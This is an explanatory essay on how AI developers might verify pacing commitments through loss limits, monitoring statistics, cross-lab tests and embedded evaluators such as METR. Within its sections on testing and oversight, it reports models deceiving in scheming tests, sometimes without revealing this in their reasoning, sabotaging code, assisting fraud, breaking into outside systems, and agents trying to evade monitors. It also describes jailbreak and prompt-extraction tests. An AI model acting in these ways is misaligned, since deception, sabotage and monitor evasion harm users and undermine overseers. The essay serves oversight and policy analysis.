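| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | almost the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, loss fell by only 0.002 while the capability score rose by 22 points. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. A loss limit of 0.89 would therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

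These figures are strong evidence that a large gain in capability can fail to show up in loss. They are weaker evidence about how much fails to show up now, because all seven models date from 2024 and 2025, when reinforcement learning was driving progress and OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. The capability score is also Anthropic's own, so outsiders have to take it on trust.

Kaplan objects that a developer could game the limit by making its loss look worse without making the model weaker. According to a Chinese report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), Kaplan thinks changes to the training method could do this with almost no downside. In most contests between AI models, developers are tempted to make their scores look better. A limit would tempt them to make their scores look worse, which is usually easier.

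The last objection is that a limit covering only pretraining will lead developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, which are tasks with a way of scoring the result, and it has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. A limit on loss could therefore slow progress in pretraining while encouraging more dangerous progress through reinforcement learning.

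Kaplan proposed that developers keep tracking loss but add the overall capability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and the degree to which AI speeds up AI research. Together these measures would catch a model like o3. Developers would still be tempted to look weak, since they can also lower a finished model's score by giving it poor tools or too little time to think. However, these measures might be safer to share, because a rival would learn very little about how to train a model from a test of whether it can evade monitoring.

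### Why the two curves cannot be compared in height

Each company measured loss on its own code. Some code is repetitive and easy to predict, so a loss of 0.8 at one company and 0.9 at another may reflect a difference in the code rather than in the models. According to Oaoage's account of Kaplan's post, readers can therefore compare only the slopes.

The figures would differ even on identical text, because the companies split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim pointed out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 225. If the first company splits the passage into 250 tokens and the second into 300, their average losses per token are 0.90 and 0.75. A common limit of 0.80 would stop the second company and let the first continue.

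Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve this part of the problem. The companies' texts would still differ, which affects the slopes of the curves as well as their heights, since the same improvement in a model may lower its loss more on one company's code than on another's. METR compares the curves cautiously for this reason. According to Techkoll's account of the comparison, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in earlier years.

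Developers' losses would be comparable if they were measured on the same text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a reasonable third party could build such a text fairly easily. The main danger with an ordinary benchmark is that developers train on the test. Under a perplexity limit, doing so would hurt them, because it would lower their loss and bring them closer to the limit. The auditor would instead have to check whether a developer had artificially raised its loss, for example by removing similar text from its training data.

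### Would a limit on loss slow anyone down?

Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, analysed a simple version of Pachocki's idea, in which developers train no model with a lower loss than today's for at least the next few months. They concluded that it would be good, though not as good as other ways of pacing.

One example of gaming a loss figure is a model that never produces the letter Z. Because it gives Z a probability of zero, its loss becomes infinite the first time a Z appears, yet it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice something so crude. Subtler cases are harder to judge, because a company may have honest reasons to change how it splits text or to train a model to predict several tokens at once. Auditors would need to read the training code and examine the data. They might also have to train the model a little further to bring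 out abilities that the company had deliberately obscured. A loss figure that a company simply announces, though precise, is therefore not a verifiable disclosure.

Companies could also keep discovering better training methods during a limit without using them. Larsen and colleagues call this stock of unused progress an overhang. If OpenAI's research continued at its 2026 pace during a six-month limit, it would accumulate enough unused progress to lower loss by almost 0.08, nearly three times the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. The company could apply all of that progress in its first training run after the limit ended, and a spy or departing employee could take it to another developer before then. Larsen and colleagues respond that nearly every way of slowing AI creates some overhang, and that the benefit of the extra time may outweigh the harm from the later burst. They would still prefer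 a scheme that also limited research into better pretraining methods, though outsiders would find that research much harder to observe than a loss figure.

They take progress after pretraining more seriously than the other problems Pachocki listed. An existing pretrained model may already be good enough that further training alone could turn it into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then help build more capable systems despite the limit. They think this makes the proposal incomplete, but not harmful unless it displaces a better one. They also note that Pachocki didn't say who would judge whether a company had complied.

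### Measuring how much of the research AI does

If the main worry is that AI will take over its own development, a developer could report on that directly. Anthropic did so in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, using three measures: how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates its compute.

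The measure of AI-led research uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI. It runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, through assistance, collaboration and leadership to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. At AL4, AI does most of a task from high-level instructions and people only supervise. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or above, and none was fully autonomous.

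To produce these numbers, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them in the most detailed tier. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks in each category, and a separate Claude model assigned the level.

This is close to what the parties to a pacing agreement would need to know, and it reveals hardly anything about training methods. However, Claude rated Claude's role in the work, and using a separate copy does not make the rating independent, since two copies of a model are likely to make the same mistakes. The records also bias the rating towards AI, because they show who wrote the code but not always who had the idea. Errors at the boundary between collaboration and AI leadership matter most, because most of the work lies just below it. If the rater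 wrongly rated one in ten collaborative tasks as AI-led, the true share of AI-led work would be about 19% instead of 26%. People could estimate this error by rating a random sample of the tasks themselves.

An error of that size could not explain the rise from under 1% to 26%, so the trend is better supported than the level. The figure would become less reliable if it had consequences. For example, a company under a 30% limit could have employees approve steps that they used to leave to Claude, or could recategorize its work. Anthropic expects the values to change if developers coordinate on pacing, and it plans to have embedded evaluators monitor them.

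Ordinary company records could be used to check the ratings. If AI is replacing researchers, spending should move from salaries to compute, and the remaining researchers should spend less time writing code and more time reviewing it. Accountants already know how to audit the change in spending.

On oversight, Anthropic reported how often its monitoring systems intervene. One system checks what an agent is about to do and can block it. In August the company analysed more than a billion agent decisions and found that this system had blocked more than 21,000 of them, or about one in every 47,000. Another system reviews work afterwards. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and people read the 50 or so with the highest priority.

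A low rate of blocking could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses most of what they do wrong. To tell these apart, an evaluator could plant forbidden actions and count how many the system stops. Catching 95 out of 100 would be useful evidence about a company's oversight, and other companies could run a similar test. The number of times an agent tried to get around its monitors would also be informative, but a company that searches harder will find more attempts and may seem worse than one that doesn't search.

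The compute measure shows how the company's computing power is split between AI development and safety research. It is the easiest of the three to check, because chips leave records of what they run. Anthropic's snapshot covered only one week, from 13 to 20 July, and the split could look very different just before a large training run than during one. Anthropic also warned that safety research usually needs much less compute than frontier training, so a small share of compute does not prove that the company is doing little safety research. Some work could also be counted under either category. For example, repairing a flawed training environment makes a model both safer and more useful.

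Lorica (2026) argued in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that AI's share of development work and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance. They are also preferable for coordination, because a loss curve or a capability score shows a rival where a company stands in the race, while the results of an oversight test mostly show how careful the company is.

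### Models that only the developer uses

All of these measures can be misleading if they leave out the newest model. The last three points on Anthropic's loss curve are internal models from August, September and November 2026, which the company had not released by early December. 机器之心 noted that the November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors and scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. OpenAI's record also included an unreleased model from November.

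The LessWrong essay on internal transparency called for companies to be open about the models they use internally. Pachocki similarly asked developers to agree on evaluations and shared transparency standards for the next generation of models, and to test each model's safety case by the time anyone first uses it. For most frontier models, first use now comes before release. According to 凤凰网科技, Kaplan thought the extra measures could work together with Amodei's proposed waiting period after a new model finishes training. The wait would give people time to examine a much stronger model before it helps build its successor.

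To verify that a developer waited the required time before using a new model for research, outsiders need to know only when training ended, when employees began that research, and whether the model was capable enough for the rule to apply. None of these facts reveals how to build the model, and the dates mean the same thing at every company. The weak point is the definition of a finished model, because a company could keep training indefinitely and use the unfinished versions in the meantime. The waiting period should therefore start when any version passes an agreed capability score, even if the company calls that version unfinished.

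Who receives the information matters more here than what it contains. By publishing its curve, Anthropic told everyone that it had a model well ahead of its best product, news that may lead a close rival to hurry. An evaluator could keep the same dates and scores confidential and tell rivals only that no model had gone into use early.

### How much is public now

Developers publish much less than these proposals would require. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers began in 2023, scores large AI companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though part of the fall may reflect new indicators and newly included companies. In 2025, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The companies disclosed least about their training data, their training compute and what happened once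 people were using their models.

The range shows that a company can disclose far more than most do and stay in business, although IBM is not competing to build the most powerful model and has less to lose by disclosing. The index measures openness to the public, so a high score may not help a rival decide whether to slow down. A company could describe its data sources and energy use in detail and still reveal nothing about a model its researchers started using last week.

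## What happens when rivals open their models to each other?

A developer can also learn about a rival by testing the rival's models. OpenAI and Anthropic tried this in the summer of 2025, when each ran its internal safety tests on the other's publicly released models. They published their results together on 27 August.

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, the models then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI (2025) reported that it had accessed the Claude models through a public API, which customers' software uses to send requests to a model. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interrupted the tests, but the models kept their safety training.

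A tester using an API sees only what a model writes. Neither company examined the other's weights, training data or methods, or tested any of its unreleased models. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August, so the published results did not cover its newest model.

### What the tests found

In one test, OpenAI hid a password in a model's instructions and tried to trick the model into revealing it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores. The Claude models were also slightly better than o3 at following their instructions when a user tried to override them.

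OpenAI then tried jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It asked 60 forbidden questions, each disguised in about 20 ways. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 scored slightly lower than o3 and o4-mini. An automatic grader had assigned the scores, and when OpenAI's researchers read the answers, they concluded that grading mistakes explained most of the gap. In one case, a landlord wanted a polite way to turn away elderly and disabled tenants. Opus 4 answered with lawful criteria, such as credit history, and explained fair-housing law. The grader marked this as a failure, apparently because it was not a blunt refusal.

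The two companies' models handled uncertainty differently. Without web search, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of factual questions. On questions about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers but also made more false statements.

OpenAI tested for scheming with 13 simulated tasks in which a model might break a rule and then lie about it, and ran each task 100 times. o3 and Sonnet 4 did best, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's models hardly differed overall. When the models deceived, o3 usually wrote in its reasoning that it planned to lie, while Opus 4 often did not. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning would probably catch o3 more easily.

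o3 also performed best among OpenAI's models in Anthropic's tests, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, such as making drugs. OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched its existing research priorities, which suggests that the exercise mostly confirmed problems OpenAI already knew about.

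OpenAI warned against drawing sweeping conclusions from the results. It had built several of the tests by searching for weaknesses in its own models, which gave Anthropic's models an advantage. Such an advantage would matter a great deal if failing a test obliged a company to pause. The companies would then have to agree on the tests beforehand, and people from both would need to read the disputed answers.

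### A second round that did not happen

OpenAI and Anthropic came close to a new agreement to stress-test each other's AI in 2026, The Information reported that September in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of that report, gives some of the terms. The agreement would have been legally binding and given each company API access to the other's commercial models, but not its unreleased ones. Each would have promised not to keep the other's data. The companies abandoned the deal at the contract stage for unknown reasons, according to coverage quoted in Ehsan's *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (2026).

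Elon Musk had proposed a broader plan in July. *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez) reported that he wanted leading developers to review one another's models before release and to hold a call every few weeks about safety and security. Rivals would see a model before customers did, though not necessarily before the developer's own researchers had started using it.

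Cooperation has since moved towards common standards. In mid-September OpenAI's policy chief said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies also plan to launch a safety standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027. Such a body could write common tests without giving any company access to a rival's models.

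Developers do not need a rival's cooperation to test its released models. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), by a team that included Anthropic researchers, described frontier models sabotaging code and assisting fraud in experiments. An agreement between rivals is useful because it can relax a model's safeguards for testing and give access to models that the public cannot use. The 2025 exercise relaxed safeguards but did not cover unreleased models, and the abandoned deal would not have covered them either.

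### The Frontier Model Forum's private channel

OpenAI and Anthropic also share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit whose other members are Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. All six signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025. It covers three types of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* defines:

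- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that weaken a model's safety or security. Examples include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in the training data.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model or manipulate it. Members can share who the attackers may be and how they work.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

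Members of the Frontier Model Forum share the information with each other through a confidential channel. In an early trial, the Forum notified researchers at other companies about several jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses for shared information, all related to safety or security. For example, a company that receives a jailbreak may use it to train its own model to resist the attack, but not to make the model more capable in general.

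The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. It credits the agreement with concrete safety improvements but gives no figures for how much members share or how quickly. The full text of the agreement is not public, and a commenter in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* complained that this made it impossible to tell whether or how it would be enforced.

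In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google announced that they were using the Frontier Model Forum to share ways to detect Chinese companies that copied their models, according to *Frontier Model Forum: AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real*. This kind of cooperation is relatively easy because it protects all three companies from the same outside competitors.

The agreement is less suited to pacing. It allows members to share information but does not require them to, so others can infer little from a member's silence about a dangerous capability. Capabilities of concern are the most relevant to a decision to slow down, but the Forum's channel reports them to rivals and so, unlike the confidential channel in Ding's model, could prompt a competitor to speed up.

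### Sharing the models that developers use internally

Under internal model transparency, a policy proposed in a LessWrong essay, any developer that uses a model internally would also have to let researchers at rival companies use it. The policy would cover the models that OpenAI and Anthropic left out of their tests.

One argument starts from the claim that companies want AI that can do AI research because a good research tool gives its owner an advantage in every field. Suppose Google DeepMind has the better model for science and Anthropic the better one for coding. Anthropic can improve its coding model, use it to speed up its own research, and overtake DeepMind in science too, so no company can risk being without such a tool.

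Suppose that Anthropic has to share its coding model. DeepMind can use it with scientific data that Anthropic lacks, so DeepMind may end up with the better science model. Anthropic has then paid for a tool that helps its rival at least as much as itself. Each company would therefore prefer to let others build the best coding models and spend its own money elsewhere. If they all do this, AI research is automated more slowly, even without a rule limiting the speed.

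Some invented numbers show when this works. Suppose a research model costs a company 6 to build and earns 2 from customers. Having a better model than its rival is worth a further 10, and being behind costs 10. If only one company builds a model, it gains 6 and the other loses 10. If both build, neither is ahead and each loses 4. Each company is better off building whether or not the other does, so both build. If they have to share their models, building no longer puts anyone ahead. A company that builds loses 4 and one that doesn't loses nothing, so neither builds.

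Unlike ordinary disclosure, internal model transparency changes the rewards for racing, so it could help even when the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma.

However, if the model earns 8 from customers instead of 2, a company gains 2 by building it even when it has to share. The author acknowledges that coding models bring in a lot of money, as Anthropic's growth has shown, and that the rule would weaken only one of the reasons for building them.

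The author also expects that opening models to rivals would make it harder for one company to pull far ahead of the rest, and would let rivals look for safety problems in internal models. The OpenAI model behind the Hugging Face incident was for internal research only, and safety researchers at Anthropic or Google DeepMind might have noticed problems that OpenAI missed. Unlike a rule requiring safety tests before internal use, this approach would not require regulators to decide which capabilities are dangerous.

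### Problems with compulsory access

In the short term, the rule would probably speed up AI progress overall, as the author admits, because companies that had fallen behind would get the leader's tools. That is a serious drawback for a pacing policy, because a slowdown is harder to negotiate among many companies near the frontier than among a few. Compulsory sharing would also shrink the leader's margin, and the race models suggest that the leader could otherwise use part of that margin for safety.

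A company could also evade the rule by giving rivals a weakened version of its model, and proving which model a company is serving is technically difficult. Or it could charge so much that rivals hardly used the model. The author considers these problems solvable but leaves the details open. A regulator could cap the price near the cost of the computing power, but it would also have to set a minimum amount of access. A company that runs thousands of copies of its model for its own research shares little if each rival can run only ten.

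The author argues that the rule would be much easier to verify than limits on computing power, because inspectors would only have to confirm that rivals can use the model available inside the company. But inspectors would also need to know that the company was not secretly using a better model, and it is hard to prove a negative. The author concedes that enforcing any rule on internal models would take far more technical capacity than the US government has.

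A rule that covered only American companies would leave Chinese developers free to continue automating their research. One proposal is to extend the rule to China. Companies that are behind gain the most from sharing, so China would probably agree and the United States would probably be reluctant.

### Sharing every discovery

The AI Futures Project has proposed a more demanding policy, which it calls total research transparency. Under its AI 2040 plan, developers would immediately publish every improvement they made to AI algorithms. This is meant to help everyone reach the same understanding of how to align AI, and to make racing less attractive. The policy is part of a proposed international agreement that would also control data centres and AI training.

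Internal model transparency is a smaller step than total research transparency, since companies would share finished models, mainly with one another, and keep their methods secret. Unlike publishing a method, sharing a model is reversible, because a company can cut off access if the agreement breaks down. Inspectors would also have less to monitor, because enforcing total research transparency would require them to find out whether any researcher had kept a discovery private.

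However, total research transparency has an advantage over sharing models if governments control the chips. A company that cannot get permission for a large training run has little use for a published method, but it can immediately use a powerful model that a rival serves, even if it has few chips of its own. Without controls on computing power, publishing every method could help everyone race faster.

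### Why developers resist

In August 2025, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude. Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* describes a dispute over terms of use, shortly after the two companies had tested each other's models. According to the LessWrong essay, OpenAI staff had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, before GPT-5 launched. The companies still published their joint results later that month. But the dispute supports the essay's premise that developers want to use one another's tools, and it makes Anthropic unlikely to volunteer its best internal model.

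Developers also fear distillation, in which a company trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Meserole (2026), the Forum's director, told a US congressional subcommittee in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* that distillation can transfer a model's capabilities without its safeguards. Ehsan points out that a rival that tests a model also collects outputs it could train on. The abandoned deal addressed this with the promise not to keep data, but neither company could easily have checked that the other had deleted its copies.

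Safety tests need relatively little access. OpenAI's jailbreak test used roughly 1,200 prompts per model and its scheming test used 1,300 runs, so a cap on requests could allow both and still hinder large-scale copying. Internal model transparency would not work with such a cap, because rivals would need to use the model for research all day. A contract could forbid them from training on its outputs, but the model's owner would struggle to prove a violation.

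Legal liability is a further deterrent. If a rival warns a company about a dangerous model and the company releases it anyway, the warning becomes evidence that the company knew of the risk. Musk said the liability "would be enormous". Ehsan argues that this makes voluntary testing unstable, because a company that agrees to it takes on a legal risk that others avoid. Requiring every company to be tested, Ehsan argues, would remove this disadvantage. The Frontier Model Forum expects companies to share less if doing so could trigger a duty to report to regulators. An outside evaluator that builds no models would have little reason to distil one, but its warnings would create the same legal risk.

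## What can an evaluator inside the company establish for those outside?

An outside evaluator can look at things that a developer would never show a rival and report only a conclusion. Others then have to trust the evaluator rather than the developer, though they still have to trust that the developer let the evaluator see enough.

How much an evaluator's report should persuade a rival depends on the evaluator's access and independence, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer is keeping its promise to pause. An evaluator confirms a real pause 95% of the time and wrongly confirms a false one 20% of the time, so a favourable report should raise the rival's estimate to 83%. If the developer picks which records the evaluator sees, and the evaluator therefore confirms 60% of false pauses, the same report should raise the estimate to only 61%.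 If the access is good but there is a 20% chance that the evaluator would approve anything, out of friendship or fear of losing its place, the estimate should rise to 73%. The rival needs to know the terms of access and the evaluator's ties to the company to judge the report, so those need to be public even when the evidence is not.

*An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a similar reason for using evaluators. Anthropic wants to be publicly accountable, but some of the relevant information would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators are meant to see that information and share their evidence and conclusions about the risks.

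### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough attempt so far is METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes a longer list from METR that includes measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning and forecasts for a future model.

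METR neither tried the unreleased models itself nor asked to. It got more access than it expected, but Anthropic could decline individual requests, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR therefore established what Anthropic's records and researchers indicated, and it would have had few ways to notice if the records had been false.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. This conclusion rests partly on measurements using AECI, Anthropic's index of overall capability. METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

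The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The benchmarks alone are therefore much stronger evidence of an acceleration than of a doubling.

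Someone who could see only the released models might not have found even that. Mowshowitz points out that the public models fit a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change of pace, but the unreleased ones make that explanation hard to sustain. METR could put an unreleased model on the same timeline by using the date when most Anthropic employees got access to it. No outsider had those dates or scores, so in this case the evaluator's position inside the company changed the answer.

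### What caused the acceleration

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled and the effects of the causes add up, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

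That 80% is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about AI's share. Another researcher said the team used to skip some experiments because coding a single idea could take up to two days. With AI's help, the team now tries far more ideas. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

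Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how people's work can speed up 12-fold while the company's progress only doubles. Cotra works at METR but did not see the unredacted assessment. A model's capability depends on training compute and on how efficiently the developer's methods use it. If compute keeps growing at its usual rate, methods must improve two to three times as fast as usual for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress in methods grows with the square root of labour, so labour must become 4 to 9 times as productive. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's estimate to about 10.

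The agreement with the polls is weaker evidence than it looks, because a poll result of 5 would also have fitted the calculation. Outsiders could still do this check with published numbers, but they cannot check the 80% because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for believing it.

### What Anthropic removed, and what a rival could still learn

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, so the public version omits most of METR's best evidence. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

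METR had the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on them. Without that right, readers would have seen an argument resting mainly on AECI and had no way to know that METR had stronger reasons. METR also disclosed that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even an outsider who is certain of METR's honesty has to rely on its judgement of that evidence.

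Sam McCandlish of Anthropic accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other labs how to go faster. According to Brinsa, METR recorded this reason without endorsing it. In March, METR (2026) had gone further when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It read the unredacted report and assessed the redactions, including whether it agreed with the stated reasons for them. An evaluator that routinely did this could tell outsiders whether a company was hiding trade secrets or embarrassing information.

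A rival could still learn from what remained after the redactions that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, that extra compute is not the reason, and that AI probably is. Mowshowitz also takes METR to have found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. A developer that had doubted whether automating its research would be worthwhile now has much less reason to doubt it. The redactions protected Anthropic's methods but still revealed its position in the race, and the race models suggest that a close rival may respond to that information by cutting safety.

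That argument is more about who should see the information than about whether to keep it secret, since the public and governments have good reason to want it too. METR could give a government the details and tell rivals only whether Anthropic had crossed an agreed threshold. Mowshowitz, following a suggestion from the journalist Kelsey Piper, wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read the full report.

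Anthropic also narrowed the assessment. METR had planned to check how the company divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped this part midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. Anthropic had published its own figures for the split in September, and outsiders still have to take them on trust. Anthropic may have had an innocent reason, but for anyone relying on the evaluator, a cancelled check is worse than a redaction, because the evaluator has still seen whatever is redacted.

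### The public report and the private one

METR also reads the private versions of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR can then compare Anthropic's public statements with its internal ones.

In August 2026, the public version of Anthropic's report said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall speedup above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

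The public sentence accurately summarized Anthropic's best guess, but it was a poor guide to whether the company might already have passed 2, which Anthropic had made a threshold. Under the company's safety policy, as Cotra explains, acceleration is dramatic when capabilities advance twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra reads METR's assessment as implying that Anthropic had already met it.

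METR was more cautious in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. The disagreement is hard to settle because the threshold uses the fastest earlier rate of progress as its baseline, while METR's figure of 1.9 compares recent progress with a period that may have been unusually slow for Anthropic. A faster baseline would give a lower multiple.

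This correction became public almost four months after the date of the models it concerned. If capabilities are advancing twice as fast as before, four months now brings about as much progress as eight months used to.

METR's previous review of this kind covered Anthropic's February report, which relied partly on a survey of how employees used Claude. METR (2026) objected that the sample was too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. From the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. A reader who learned only that METR agreed with Anthropic would have missed most of the review's value.

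An October review also agreed with a company's conclusion but found its evidence inadequate. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples left out of the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

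Anthropic could have vetoed the review by Jurkovic and colleagues or redacted any part of it, but did neither. Two weeks later, most of the best evidence was removed from METR's assessment of research acceleration. The outcomes probably differed because Jurkovic and colleagues worked from a single internal report, while the acceleration team had seen the company's training metrics. An evaluator with deeper access has more evidence for its verdict, but the company will also want to remove more of it.

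### What evaluators find by testing

Evaluators can also test a company's safeguards directly. METR's *Updates* record two such exercises in 2026. In one, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal AI agents. METR ran a similar exercise at OpenAI with an employee of Redwood Research, another safety organisation, and published the results in October. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny.

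These tests depend less on the company keeping honest records, since an attack that gets past a monitor shows a weakness whatever the company has written about it. A failed attack shows less, because three weeks may not have been long enough to find one that works.

Preparing evidence for an evaluator can also expose problems. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, the company noticed a set that its search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. METR had not yet found anything itself. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

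### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that METR's staff would have access similar to its own employees'. Six METR staff now have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require narrow redactions. It is also working with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which have less access and more limited rights to publish.

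OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with four organisations that would work inside the company. OpenAI had let outsiders test early versions of its models before release since GPT-4, but those tests examined a product.

| | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | METR | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
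| Scope | Continuing, employee-like access | A scope agreed with each organisation |
| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | The assessors publish independently |
| The company's control | Can require narrow redactions | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

OpenAI's plan spreads the work over more organisations, so a mistake or bias at one does less damage. But an assessor with a fixed scope may not be free to follow a clue outside it. Anthropic's arrangement looks broader, though a company that can decline individual requests and drop a planned check also controls the scope in practice. OpenAI's right to ask for delays could matter as much as redaction, because a true report that a rival has started a large training run is of little use to the other parties after the run has finished.

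METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no payment for its evaluations. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it free access and tokens, which it also uses for its own research and engineering.

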